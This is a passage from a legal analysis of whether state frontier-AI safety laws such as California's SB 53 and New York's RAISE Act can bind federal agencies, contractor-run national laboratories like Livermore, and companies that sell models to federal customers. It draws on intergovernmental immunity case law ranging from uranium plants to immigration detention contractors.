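California did not appeal the ruling on masks, but the federal government appealed the ruling on identification. The Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked the identification rule on February 19. California compared the rule to a speed limit at the March 3 argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *California ICE Identification Law Draws Ninth Circuit Criticism* (2026).

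On April 22, the three judges unanimously disagreed with Snyder and blocked the rule for the rest of the appeal. Judge Bennett wrote in the opinion that she had "asked the wrong question." He explained that courts consider the degree of interference when a state regulates federal contractors or private employers, but that a state may not interfere at all by regulating the government itself, even if the state's own officers must follow the same rule. He relied on Holmes's observation in *Johnson* that even a law against murder cannot control a federal marshal who is carrying out federal law. Holmes was recalling *In re Neagle*, an 1890 case in which the Court freed a marshal whom California had charged with murder for killing a man while guarding a Supreme Court justice.

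Bennett accepted that general rules might sometimes bind federal employees, but only for conduct "that any ordinary citizen could perform," such as turning a corner. California's law covered only law enforcement, and ordinary citizens don't carry out planned arrests or police a crowd. He also refused to weigh the public safety concerns behind the act, holding that once the government had shown a likely violation of the Supremacy Clause, the public interest favored stopping it. A court would probably respond the same way to a state that enforced an AI law against a federal agency, however good the state's evidence of catastrophic risk.

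Those were preliminary rulings about who was likely to win. At a later argument, the government told the judges that nothing had changed, according to Law360's *Calif. Law Requiring Cop ID Can't Apply To Feds, 9th Circ. Told*. On October 14, a unanimous panel again found the identification rule likely unconstitutional as a direct regulation (McMorris, 2026, *Appeals Court Blocks ICE ID Requirement*). On November 17, Snyder permanently barred California from enforcing the mask and identification laws against federal agents (Velie, 2026, *Judge bars California from unmasking ICE agents*).

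In August 2026 a federal judge found that similar measures in New York also probably violated the Supremacy Clause, according to Police1's *N.Y. can’t ban federal agents from wearing face coverings, judge rules* (2026).

### Is training a model like turning a corner?

The California rulings don't settle the question for AI, because companies also train models. A state could quote Bennett's phrase and argue that a frontier AI law governs conduct that ordinary citizens can perform, though only those with a few hundred million dollars can train such a model. That makes an AI law easier to defend on this point than a rule that applies only to police.

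A state probably still could not defend regulating NASA's training run on the ground that private companies also train models. The states lost *Johnson*, *Mayo* and *Hancock* even though ordinary citizens also drive trucks and distribute fertilizer, and private power plants also burn coal. Bennett relied on *Johnson* and *Mayo* for the rule, so the phrase about ordinary citizens is hard to read as confining the immunity to things that only governments do. The Court in *Mayo* treated fertilizer distribution as a function of government because a federal department was doing it under a federal program. NASA's training run would fit that description.

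The street-corner example also gives a state only limited help. How a postal driver turns is incidental to delivering the mail, but if NASA set out to build a frontier model, testing, securing and releasing it would be central to the work. Holmes also limited his suggestion to matters on which the United States has not spoken. The White House's budget office issued rules in 2025 on how agencies must manage high-impact uses of AI, so a court might well find that the United States has spoken on at least part of the subject.

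Some state law would probably still apply to employees' conduct outside the training itself. A NASA engineer driving to Ames to start the training run has to obey the speed limit. An engineer who stole a colleague's laptop could face a state theft charge, because the theft was not part of the federal job.

The California litigation leaves a little doubt about the framework duty. The No Vigilantes Act's requirement to post a written identification policy is the closest either law comes to a duty to publish a safety framework. Snyder held in February that the federal government lacked standing to challenge that requirement because it had not shown a concrete injury that would let it sue. The government did not contest this when it asked the Ninth Circuit for an injunction, so Bennett's opinion does not decide whether a state can make a federal agency post a policy, though his reasoning suggests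 that it can't. The government would also have a much clearer injury if an AI law threatened NASA with a $1 million penalty for failing to publish a framework.

### Suing the agency for a penalty

Even if a court held that the RAISE Act bound NASA, sovereign immunity would still protect the agency's budget. New York's Attorney General could collect a civil penalty only if Congress had consented to that kind of suit, and consent to state regulation does not automatically include consent to fines.

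The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992). Ohio wanted penalties for past pollution at a federal uranium plant at Fernald, near Cincinnati. In two statutes, Congress had required federal facilities to follow state rules on water pollution and hazardous waste, and the department accepted that it could be liable for some fines, such as those a court imposes to make an agency obey its orders. But the Court found that neither statute clearly waived immunity from fines meant to punish past violations, so Ohio could not collect them.

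A state could get into court more easily if it sought a court order instead of money, because the federal Administrative Procedure Act allows many suits against agencies when the plaintiff doesn't seek damages. But the state would then have to show that NASA had broken a law that binds the agency, and intergovernmental immunity would defeat that claim. Suing the NASA engineer who started the training run wouldn't solve the problem either, because an engineer who did what the agency lawfully assigned could raise the same defense that freed the marshal in *Neagle*.

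## Is a national laboratory still immune when a contractor runs it?

NASA's own staff would train the model at Ames, but a private company's employees would start the job at Lawrence Livermore. California's Attorney General could sue that company without naming a federal agency. The company would argue that its work is the government's work. The Supreme Court has accepted that argument for safety rules at a federal uranium plant but rejected it for taxes on the companies that ran Oak Ridge, Sandia and Los Alamos.

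### Who owns, runs and pays for a laboratory

Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, and federal employees run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The use of contractors goes back to the early atomic program, when the government wanted to keep control of nuclear materials but needed private industry's expertise.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New Mexico* (1982) describes these contracts. The government owned the laboratories at Sandia and Los Alamos. When a contractor bought equipment for them, ownership passed directly from the seller to the United States. The contractor hired and supervised the staff, placed orders in its own name and ran daily operations, subject to the government's general direction. It paid its employees and suppliers only with Treasury money, held in a special bank account. If the funding stopped, the contractor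 could stop work.

An operator may therefore own almost nothing. Sandia Corporation, a subsidiary of the telephone equipment maker Western Electric, took no fee and owned only $1,000 in US bonds. The chemical company Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge in the early 1960s, had no investment in the site. It employed about 12,000 people there and earned a fee of about $2.75 million a year, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Boyd* (1964). The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Energy Department, could direct any part of the work. Where the Commission gave no instructions, Carbide had to use its own judgment.

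Livermore works much the same way. The Energy Department sets the laboratory's program, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, its nuclear weapons agency. Congress supplies most of the money. The operator's employees make most of the daily decisions. For a frontier model, these might include what data to use, which tests to run and when to stop training.

### The bolt on the scaffold

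In July 1980, a maintenance mechanic named Esto Miller caught his glove on a protruding bolt, fell from a scaffold and broke his ankle at a uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio. The United States owned the plant, which was the only one making nuclear fuel for the Navy, and Goodyear Atomic Corporation ran it under contract.

Miller received about $9,000 from Ohio's workers' compensation program and then applied for more. Ohio's constitution added 15 to 50 percent to an award if the employer had broken a specific state safety rule, and one of those rules banned projecting parts on scaffolds. The increase would have been between $1,328 and $4,429, and the state would have recovered it by raising Goodyear's insurance premiums. The Justice Department, which supported Goodyear in the Supreme Court, said the company's contract already required it to follow a detailed federal standard on scaffolds.

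In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), Justice Thurgood Marshall concluded that *Hancock* had already settled whether a private operator affected the plant's immunity. The federal sites that did not need Kentucky's permits in *Hancock* included a uranium plant at Paducah, which a contractor also ran. Both plants carried out a federal mission with federal property and under federal control. A state therefore may not directly regulate a federally owned facility that performs a federal function, even if a contractor does the work, unless Congress clearly authorizes the regulation.

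Goodyear argued that Ohio's extra award amounted to direct regulation. Marshall did not decide that question, because he found that Congress had allowed the award. A 1936 statute let states apply their workers' compensation laws to federal property "in the same way and to the same extent" as elsewhere. Goodyear accepted that the statute covered Miller's basic award but argued that it did not cover an extra award for breaking state safety rules. Marshall answered that eight states, including Ohio, had such extra awards in 1936, and he presumed that Congress knew about them.

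Congress had also rejected a proposal to apply state safety laws directly to federal projects, but Ohio still won by six votes to two. Marshall thought Congress could reasonably have refused direct regulation and still accepted some indirect pressure, since Goodyear could ignore Ohio's rules and pay more if someone got hurt.

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought this distinction was unrealistic. Ohio's workplace rules filled more than 200 pages, and White argued that charging an employer for breaking them was a way of making it obey them. But he agreed with Marshall that the law had to treat a contractor-run plant as a federal instrumentality, so all eight justices who took part accepted the point that matters most to Livermore. *Hancock* supports the same point, because the contractor-run plant there did escape state regulation. A state lawyer would therefore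 have only a weak argument that the point was unnecessary to the result in Ohio's case, which Ohio won.

California would also need something like the 1936 statute, and Congress has passed nothing comparable for state AI laws. Even that statute has limits, since Washington State lost when it relied on the modern version in *United States v. Washington*.

### A California clean-up law

The Ninth Circuit applied the rule from *Goodyear* to a California law on the Santa Susana Field Laboratory, a former rocket and reactor site near Los Angeles. A reactor there partly melted down in 1959. The Energy Department accepted responsibility for the radioactive contamination and hired Boeing to clean it up. In 2003 the department adopted a plan that would make the land safe for industry, recreation or suburban homes.

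A 2007 California law went further, requiring the site to be clean enough for farmers who ate only what they raised there. It also made it a crime to sell the land before the site met that standard. The state did not dispute an estimate that cleaning the groundwater to that level could take 50,000 years.

In *The Boeing Company v. Raphael* (2014), which lawyers usually cite as *Boeing v. Movassaghi*, the Ninth Circuit struck the law down. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld found that the law affected nearly every decision in the department's clean-up, including the sampling, methods and cost. The department's use of Boeing instead of federal employees did not change the analysis. He also found that the law discriminated against the federal government and its contractor because it imposed a stricter standard on this site than on others in the state.

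Boeing owned most of the Santa Susana site, and the Energy Department leased its research area from the company. Immunity can therefore protect a contractor doing federal work even on private land. But it did not protect Boeing's own commercial nuclear work there, which California had long licensed under an agreement with the Atomic Energy Commission that Congress had authorized.

Kleinfeld also cited a 1991 Ninth Circuit decision that California could not apply its licensing requirements for construction contractors to federal contractors. That decision would help a laboratory operator resist a rule such as New York's ban on operating without a disclosure statement, but it would not bind a court in New York.

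California could distinguish *Movassaghi* from a case about SB 53. The clean-up law singled out one site and replaced a standard that the department had already chosen. SB 53 applies to every developer above the same thresholds and lets developers choose most of their own safety measures. The ruling on discrimination would therefore be of little use to Livermore's operator, but the operator could still use the ruling on direct regulation, which did not depend on whether California had singled anyone out.

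### Why a state can tax the same company

Tennessee taxed contractors on the property they used in their work, whoever owned it. Union Carbide and H. K. Ferguson, a construction company, paid the tax on their work at Oak Ridge. They and the Atomic Energy Commission then sued for a refund. They argued that the contractors had no money at risk and used the property only for the government's benefit, so the tax really fell on the United States.

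The Court disagreed in *Boyd*. Both companies worked for profit and could lose their contracts if they performed badly. The commission could have run the plant with its own employees but had chosen private companies for their skill and judgment. The companies were therefore using the property for their own business as well as the government's, and Tennessee could tax that use.

New Mexico taxed contractors at Sandia and Los Alamos on the property they used and on their gross receipts, which included the federal money they spent on salaries and other internal costs. Two years into the litigation, the government amended its contracts to describe the contractors as its agents for certain purposes. The Supreme Court gave this little weight and unanimously upheld the taxes in *New Mexico*. To be immune from a state tax, a contractor has to "stand in the Government's shoes," meaning the two are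 so closely connected that a court can't realistically treat them as separate, at least for the activity the state is taxing.

That test is very hard to meet. In 1960 the Court affirmed, without an opinion, a ruling that protected the chemical company du Pont, which ran a South Carolina plant for a total fee of one dollar. *Boyd* later limited that result to its unusual facts. Livermore's operator earns a real fee, so it would probably have to pay a tax like New Mexico's.

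Justice White wrote the opinion in *Boyd*, which held that Union Carbide was not a federal instrumentality. In his *Goodyear* dissent 24 years later, he wrote that the plant was a federal instrumentality. The two opinions are consistent because courts decide a tax case by who owes the money and a regulation case by whose work the state is trying to control.

If California taxes the operator's fee at Livermore, the operator owes the tax and the weapons program continues as before, perhaps at a slightly higher cost to the Energy Department. If California instead forbids the operator to use a new weapons model until the model has passed certain tests, the department has to wait for its model, even though the order applies only to the operator.

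In *Movassaghi*, California cited the tax cases to argue that Boeing also had to stand in the government's shoes to be immune. Judge Kleinfeld replied that those taxes had not controlled what the contractors had to do under their contracts or how they did it.

The line between taxing and regulating isn't perfectly clear. A tax can be high enough to stop an activity, and *New Mexico* notes that a state tax on contractors is invalid if it substantially interferes with federal work. A regulation can be so light that it has much the same effect as a small tax. The basic transparency report, for example, would take the operator's staff a few hours and leave the model unchanged.

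### The promise to obey "applicable" state law

Livermore's operator may seem to have given up its immunity by contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *970.0470-2 Contract clause* (2000) requires Energy Department contracting officers to put a standard clause on legal compliance in every management and operating contract, the type that covers most of the laboratories. That clause, *970.5204-2 Laws, regulations, and DOE directives* (2000), requires the operator to comply with "applicable Federal, State, and local laws and regulations" unless the appropriate regulatory agency has granted relief in writing.

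California could argue that the operator agreed to obey state law, which includes SB 53. The operator couldn't object that the contract never mentions SB 53. The department may attach a list of applicable laws, but the list is only for information, and the operator has to obey applicable laws that aren't on it.

The argument fails because the clause covers only "applicable" laws. If the Constitution prevents California from applying SB 53 to the laboratory's work, SB 53 is not an applicable law and the clause does not require the operator to follow it. If the Constitution allows California to apply it, the operator already had to comply, and the clause only makes a breach of state law a breach of the federal contract as well. A standard clause that covers everything from parking rules to pesticide laws is also unlikely to count as a waiver of immunity, which must be clear and can come only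 from Congress.

The clause might still be useful evidence for California. If a court asked how much SB 53 would interfere with the laboratory, the state could point out that the department expects its operators to follow many ordinary state laws while doing federal work.

The department could strengthen the operator's position by giving it clearer instructions. *970.0470-1 General* explains that the department's orders and manuals can bind an operator through a contract clause. If one of them forbade the operator to publish anything about how it tests weapons models, SB 53 would not override that ban, because by its own terms the statute does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

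No court has interpreted that phrase. "Strictly" suggests that the operator must be unable to comply with both the contract and state law. A federal order to follow a different testing process might not meet that standard, because the operator could follow that process and also publish a framework describing it.

### California sues Livermore's operator

Suppose the National Nuclear Security Administration orders a frontier model to help maintain nuclear weapons. Livermore's operator, which together with its affiliates has more than $500 million in revenue, trains the model on El Capitan but publishes no safety framework. The Energy Department has neither required nor forbidden it to publish one. California's Attorney General sues the operator in state court for a $1 million penalty.

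#### Moving the case to federal court

The operator would probably first try to move the case to federal court, a step called removal, under a statute that protects federal officers and people "acting under" them. Removal would matter here because *Movassaghi* binds federal trial judges in California but not California's own courts.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish* (2026) lists the requirements for removal. The party seeking it must be a federal agency or officer or someone acting under one. The lawsuit must relate to an act done under federal authority. The party must also have a plausible federal defense, even if that defense might eventually fail.

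The *Chevron* case concerned the second requirement. A Louisiana parish had sued Chevron over coastal damage, including from oil production during the Second World War. Chevron's predecessor had a federal contract to refine crude oil into aviation fuel, but the contract didn't specify how to obtain the crude. The Court held that the lawsuit still related to the federal refining work, because the predecessor had produced much of the crude for its own refinery. The connection has to be closer than "tenuous, remote, or peripheral," but the government need not have ordered the conduct that the lawsuit challenges.

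Livermore's operator has an easier case for removal than Chevron did. *Chevron* gives the operator most of an answer if California objects that nobody in the federal government told it not to publish a framework, because training the model was the federal job itself and the framework concerns how the operator did that job. A company that operates a federal weapons laboratory under the department's supervision is very likely to be "acting under" federal officers. Its federal defense would be intergovernmental immunity.

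The operator could also sue before California does, as Boeing did at Santa Susana. It would need to show that the state law was causing it a real injury. Boeing showed this easily because the law stopped it from selling its own land. Livermore's operator might point to a threatened penalty or the cost of complying.

#### The immunity defense

The operator's argument would follow *Goodyear* closely. The government owns El Capitan, maintaining nuclear weapons is a federal function, and the operator works under the Energy Department's direction. Congress has not authorized California to regulate the work.

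California's best reply would be that the operator is still a private company. In the 2026 police identification case, Judge Bennett wrote that courts consider the degree of interference when a state regulates federal contractors. California could argue that SB 53 interferes little because it mostly requires paperwork and already makes allowances for national security and lawful federal activity.

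It isn't obvious how to reconcile Bennett's statement with *Goodyear*. The best explanation may be that *Goodyear* covers contractors that run a federal facility for the government, while the interference test covers the much larger group of companies that sell the government goods and services. Livermore's operator belongs in the first group, at least when it works on the department's own program.

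The operator would have a good argument even under the interference test. Because SB 53 would also make the operator follow its own framework, a state court could decide whether the operator had properly tested a weapons model before using it. That comes close to what Kleinfeld objected to in *Movassaghi*, where California had dictated how Boeing did the work the government hired it to do.

California could also use Marshall's point about indirect pressure to argue that the operator may pay the penalty and carry on. But Marshall was explaining what Congress might have meant to allow in the 1936 statute, and he left open whether Ohio's award would have been valid without it. That award also applied only after an injury, whereas SB 53 orders every large frontier developer to publish a framework and penalizes those that do not comply.

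A court would therefore probably dismiss the case because of intergovernmental immunity, though this is an inference from rulings about uranium plants and contaminated soil. California would have a better chance of requiring the basic transparency report, but the operator would have to produce one only if it gave the model to a third party to use.

#### The separate defense for contractors

If the immunity defense failed, the operator could try another from a 1940 Supreme Court case, *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* The government had hired Ross to build dikes to change the course of the Missouri River. The river washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsley family's farm, and the family sued the company. The Court held that Ross was not liable, because the government had the power to authorize the work and Ross had done only what the government told it to do.

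In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (February 25, 2026, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court rejected contractors' common description of this as "derivative sovereign immunity." The phrase implies that the government's protection from lawsuits passes to contractors along with the work.

GEO ran an immigration detention center in Colorado for the federal government. Alejandro Menocal, who had been detained there, sued on behalf of other detainees. He objected to a policy that made them clean common areas without pay, under threat of solitary confinement, and to a program that paid $1 a day for other work. GEO said its contract had authorized and directed both policies. The trial judge found that the contract did not direct GEO to adopt them and refused to dismiss the case. GEO appealed without waiting for a trial.

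All nine justices agreed that the contractor had to wait until the case was over to appeal. Justice Elena Kagan explained that someone with immunity from suit can avoid a trial even if they broke the law. A contractor relying on *Yearsley* argues that it did nothing unlawful because it stayed within valid federal instructions. That is an ordinary defense, so losing on it before trial doesn't allow an immediate appeal. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result, but he thought courts should ask whether an important public interest requires an early appeal, and he found none in this case.

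Livermore's operator would have trouble relying on *Yearsley* on these facts. The Energy Department told it to train a model but said nothing about a safety framework, so the operator, like GEO, made its own choice about the framework. The result might be different if the department had ordered it in writing to keep its testing methods secret. Such an order would also help the operator under federal cost rules, which generally prevent a contractor from charging the government for a fine under state law unless it incurred the fine by following specific contract terms or written instructions.

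It is also unclear whether *Yearsley* covers a state's claim for a civil penalty, since the original case was a landowner's suit for compensation. If the defense does apply, it may add little to intergovernmental immunity, because the department can validly tell the operator to ignore SB 53 only if SB 53 doesn't bind the department's program.

*Menocal* may also affect when an operator can appeal a ruling that rejects its immunity defense. Despite its name, intergovernmental immunity is an argument that a state law can't validly apply to certain work. That sounds more like the ordinary defense Kagan described than a right to avoid trial. The Court did not decide which it is, but if courts treat it as an ordinary defense, an operator that loses an early ruling on SB 53 may have to go through a trial before it can appeal.

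### Would the whistleblower rules fare better?

Suppose an engineer at Livermore is responsible for preventing dangerous failures in the weapons model. The operator fires her after she warns a federal inspector that it guards the model's weights so poorly that a foreign government could steal them and build a weapon.

SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to every frontier developer, so the operator's revenue would matter much less here than it does for the framework. The engineer is a "covered employee," a term limited to people who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If she shows that her warning contributed to her firing, the operator must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief, and an appeal does not automatically suspend that order.

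California would have a stronger case here, because the rules mainly govern how a private employer treats its own staff. In *New Mexico*, the government acknowledged that its contractors might be independent when they hired and supervised employees, and maintained that those employees could not bring labor grievances against the United States. An operator would find it awkward to claim now that firing an engineer was a federal act. A rule against punishing her for an honest warning also leaves the Energy Department free to decide what the model is for and how to build it.

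Federal law protects many contractor employees who report dangers, and the department has its own complaint process for them. These protections don't necessarily rule out state claims. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court let a worker at a private nuclear fuel plant sue under state law even though a federal statute protected nuclear whistleblowers. But the plant wasn't a federal facility, so the case didn't involve intergovernmental immunity.

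Whether SB 53 protects an employee would depend on what she warns about. The act protects an employee who reasonably believes she is reporting a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. Because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, it might not protect an engineer who says that the weapons program itself is too dangerous. The exclusion doesn't cover theft by a foreign government, which is not part of the program. The act also protects reports that a developer has broken its main safety rules. If those rules can't bind the operator, there may be no violation to report, although the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe there was one.

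Federal secrecy law also limits SB 53's protections. The act lets covered employees take their concerns to California's Attorney General, but giving classified information to someone without clearance can be a federal crime. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so it wouldn't protect that disclosure. The engineer could still use the act's other channels, including managers and federal authorities, if the person she told had the right clearance.

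The employer's duty to notify employees of their rights would be easier to defend than some of its other duties, because it would hardly affect the laboratory's work. A large frontier developer must also run an anonymous reporting system, send the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. The operator could argue that these duties give the state control over how a weapons laboratory investigates its own safety problems.

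An order reinstating the engineer would be the hardest to defend if her job required a security clearance. The federal government decides who gets a clearance, and courts rarely question its judgment. SB 53 lets a court strike down an invalid application of the law and keep the rest, so a judge might let the engineer recover lost pay but refuse to put her back to work on the weapons model.

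## Is a company immune when it trains on a federal machine or for a federal customer?

Livermore's operator exists to run a federal laboratory, whereas most companies that train frontier models sell to federal agencies and many other customers. Selling to a federal agency does not make a company immune from state law, just as a bakery that supplies an army base must still pay the state's minimum wage.

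Courts usually let a state law raise the price of what the government buys, but they are much less willing to let a state decide what the government may buy or from whom. In 1943 the Supreme Court allowed Pennsylvania to enforce its minimum milk price against a dairy that sold to an army camp. In 1958 it barred California from requiring state approval of the rates that carriers negotiated with the government for moving federal property.

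### Labels on liquor bottles

In 1986 Congress told the military to buy spirits from the most competitive source. For the clubs and shops on the two air bases in North Dakota, that was usually a distributor outside the state. North Dakota worried that people would divert this cheap liquor into ordinary stores. It already required everyone who brought liquor into the state to file a monthly report, and it now also required out-of-state distillers to label each bottle bound for a base as for use only there.

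A label cost three to five cents, but a distiller also had to keep the labeled bottles separate through production and shipping. Five suppliers stopped shipping to the bases, and a sixth raised its prices by up to $20.50 a case.

In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the state's reporting rule and five upheld its labeling rule, but no opinion on the labeling rule won a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, thought intergovernmental immunity didn't apply because both rules operated against suppliers and treated the government no worse than anyone else. He wrote that any further protection for suppliers had to come from Congress, through preemption.

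Justice William Brennan, also writing for four justices, thought suppliers were immune whenever a state law "actually and substantially interferes with specific federal programs." He concluded that the labels interfered in this way, but that the government had not shown that the reports did.

Justice Antonin Scalia cast the deciding vote to uphold the labeling requirement because the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition, gives states special power over liquor imports. States have no comparable power over AI, so California and New York would do better to rely on the ruling about the reporting requirement.

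Most of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act resemble those reports, because they make a developer disclose information but don't stop a federal agency from buying the developer's model. A company that sells the Pentagon the same model it sells everyone else would therefore probably have to comply.

A model built for an intelligence agency is a harder case because a summary of catastrophic risks might reveal what the model can do, whereas North Dakota's reports listed quantities of liquor. The company could use that possible disclosure as evidence of interference under Brennan's approach, but under Stevens's it would need a federal law that conflicts with the state's demand, such as the rules on classified information.

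### A builder without a license

In 1954 a construction company called Leslie Miller won a contract to build facilities at an air base in Arkansas. Three months after work began, the state charged the company with bidding and building without a state contractor's license. A trial court convicted and fined the company.

Federal law told the military to choose a "responsible" bidder, taking into account experience, finances and past performance. Arkansas's licensing board considered much the same factors. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the company's conviction because the license requirement gave the board "a virtual power of review" over the military's choice. The Court relied on *Johnson v. Maryland*, the mail truck case, even though Leslie Miller was a private company.

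SB 53 contains nothing like a license. The RAISE Act comes closer, because it bans operating without filing a disclosure statement and paying the regulator's assessment. But New York's office, unlike the Arkansas board, wouldn't judge anyone's competence. New York also has an ordinary interest in knowing who sells AI models to its residents.

A court might therefore separate a company's federal work from the rest of its business. New York could probably require a company that sells models to the public to register and pay, even if the Pentagon was also a customer. The state would have much more trouble stopping the company from performing the Pentagon's contract over an out-of-date filing. No court has ruled on either point.

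SB 1047's ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have resembled the Arkansas license even more closely. If the Defense Department had ordered a model after deciding its risks were acceptable, the ban could have let California overrule that decision.

Stevens and Brennan also disagreed about why Leslie Miller had won. Stevens treated the case as preemption, since the state's licensing requirement conflicted with federal purchasing law, while Brennan treated it as immunity. The difference could decide an AI company's case if a federal official wrote an unusual testing requirement into its contract without any statute or regulation behind it. The company could argue under Brennan's view that a state law substantially interfered with the federal program, but under Stevens's view it would first have to find a federal law that displaced the state's.

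### The immigration detention cases

The current dispute over this question concerns private companies that hold immigration detainees for the federal government. In 2019 California banned private detention centers, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relied on for nearly all its detention in the state. Another agency occupied the one facility ICE owned there, and ICE's agreements with local governments gave it only 220 beds.

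ICE's contractor GEO Group and the United States both sued. Eight of eleven Ninth Circuit judges found in *The GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) that the ban probably violated the Supremacy Clause. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen reasoned that if a state can't require a federal contractor to get a license, it can't ban the contractor altogether. It made no difference that the ban applied to companies and not to ICE, because ICE would have had to change its whole approach to detention in California.

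But Nguyen also rejected the idea that contractors have the same immunity as agencies, writing that an earlier Ninth Circuit opinion equating the two "spoke too broadly." She explained that states may enforce many general laws against contractors, as long as those laws don't control federal operations. Chief Judge Mary Murguia and two colleagues dissented. They would have upheld the ban because it regulated the government only indirectly and did not discriminate against it.

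The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, divided along similar lines in *CoreCivic v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025). New Jersey had barred private companies from making or renewing contracts to detain immigrants, which threatened a detention center CoreCivic ran in Elizabeth. Judge Stephanos Bibas, writing for the 2–1 majority, held that a state can't regulate private parties in a way that severely undercuts a federal function. Judge Thomas Ambro dissented because the law did not regulate the federal government directly.

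A law that raises a contractor's costs is easier to defend than a ban. GEO usually paid detainees at its center in Tacoma, Washington, $1 a day for jobs such as cooking and cleaning. A jury awarded the detainees about $17.3 million in back pay under the state's minimum wage law, and a judge ordered GEO to pay the state another $5.9 million.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Nwauzor v. The GEO Group, Inc* (2025), two of three judges rejected the company's immunity and preemption defenses. Bloomberg Law's *Private Prison Operator Fails to Undo $23 Million Verdict* (2025) quotes a passage stating that the wage law "applies equally" to private employers whether or not they have a contract with ICE. Murguia was in the majority this time. Judge Mark Bennett, who later wrote the opinion on police identification, dissented, objecting that Washington did not pay the minimum wage to people in its own facilities.

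The full court declined to rehear the case in August 2025. Judge Patrick Bumatay warned in dissent that states could now impair any federal policy by regulating contractors instead of agencies. Judge Daniel Collins, joined by two other judges, also dissented, largely for the reasons Bennett had given (Ninth Circuit order in *Nwauzor v. The GEO Group, Inc*, 2025).

GEO Group (2026) argued in its petition to the Supreme Court that the federal appeals courts disagree about how immunity applies when states regulate contractors. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, urged the justices to take the case. They declined on December 7, 2026, without giving reasons, according to IANS's *US top court leaves detainee pay ruling intact* (2026). The same day, they declined to hear a separate GEO appeal over state health and safety rules at the Tacoma center.

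A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the disagreement between Stevens and Brennan remains unresolved. Meanwhile, *Newsom* and *Nwauzor* bind federal trial judges in California.

SB 53 is mostly like the law in *Nwauzor*, since it doesn't forbid a company from training or selling a model. To defeat it, a company would have to show that the law controlled something the agency had decided, not just that compliance made a federal contract more expensive.

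A court might well find that California doesn't stop the Pentagon from getting a model by requiring the company to follow its own safety framework. Suppose the framework promises that the company will not deploy a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks unless certain safeguards are in place, and the Pentagon orders such a model without them. Delivering it would break the promise and expose the company to a penalty. But the company wrote the framework and could add an exception for military customers. SB 53 only requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

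These rulings don't bind the Second Circuit. But in *Newsom*, Nguyen quoted one of that court's decisions, *United States v. Town of Windsor* (1985), which found that enforcing a rule against contractors "would have the same effect as direct enforcement against the Government." A company challenging the RAISE Act would rely on that sentence. New York would answer that its reasoning fits rules about how to do federal work better than rules about reporting on it.

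### When a federal contract conflicts with state law

Lawmakers can avoid some of these disputes by making the state law give way to federal contracts, as SB 1047 and SB 53 do in different ways. The amended RAISE Act has no such provision: its section on exceptions covers only academic research at New York colleges and universities and a state-backed AI research consortium, and the rest of the act doesn't mention federal contracts.

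| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to a strictly conflicting federal contract | Yes, for the main duties on developers | Yes, for the whole act | No |
| Expressly keeps its duties for uses outside the contract | Yes | No | Has no exception to limit |
| Lets developers redact published documents for national security | Not by name, but allows redactions for public safety and for information that is confidential by law | Yes | Yes |

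SB 1047's exception covered only the section on developers, so the bill's whistleblower rules and its duties on computing clusters would have applied regardless of what a federal contract required. The bill would also have let the Attorney General see unredacted safety protocols on request. SB 53 requires a developer to keep the unredacted text for five years but does not expressly give the Attorney General the same right to see it.

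#### A contract that keeps evaluations secret

Suppose the Defense Department hires a large AI company to train a frontier model, and the contract forbids the company from disclosing the results of its safety evaluations. The company delivers the finished model to the department.

Under SB 53, delivering the model to the department counts as deployment unless the department takes it mainly to develop or evaluate it. The company would normally have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It can't do that without breaking its contract, so it doesn't have to comply with that requirement.

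But the state law stops applying only "to the extent" that it conflicts with the contract. The company would still have to publish its framework, the model's release date and how much outside evaluators took part, unless the contract made those secret too. It would also have to report critical incidents if it could do so without revealing the secret results.

Many real contracts don't ban disclosure outright. A standard Defense Department clause bars contractors from releasing certain information without the contracting officer's written approval. California could argue that no strict conflict exists until the company has asked for approval and the officer has refused. The company might reply that a state can't make it press its own customer for approval, and SB 53 doesn't settle the dispute.

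SB 53 also does not require the department to have a good reason for the secrecy. A company that disliked the act could ask a friendly agency to add a confidentiality clause, and the exception would give California no way to challenge the agency's motive. But the exception covers only contracts between a federal body and the developer itself, so it might not help a company that supplied its model through a defense contractor.

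The exception can also affect employees. SB 53 bars frontier developers from signing contracts that stop their risk staff from reporting serious dangers to the Attorney General. If the Defense Department's contract prohibited those reports, it would override SB 53, because the exception covers the whole act. An ordinary employment agreement would not override it, since no federal body is a party to the agreement.

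In New York, the company would have to rely on redactions first. The New York State Senate allowed redactions for national security, trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, and compliance with federal or state law. A contract is not a law, but evaluations of a military model would often fit one of the other grounds. The company would have less protection for the risk summaries it sends to the state.

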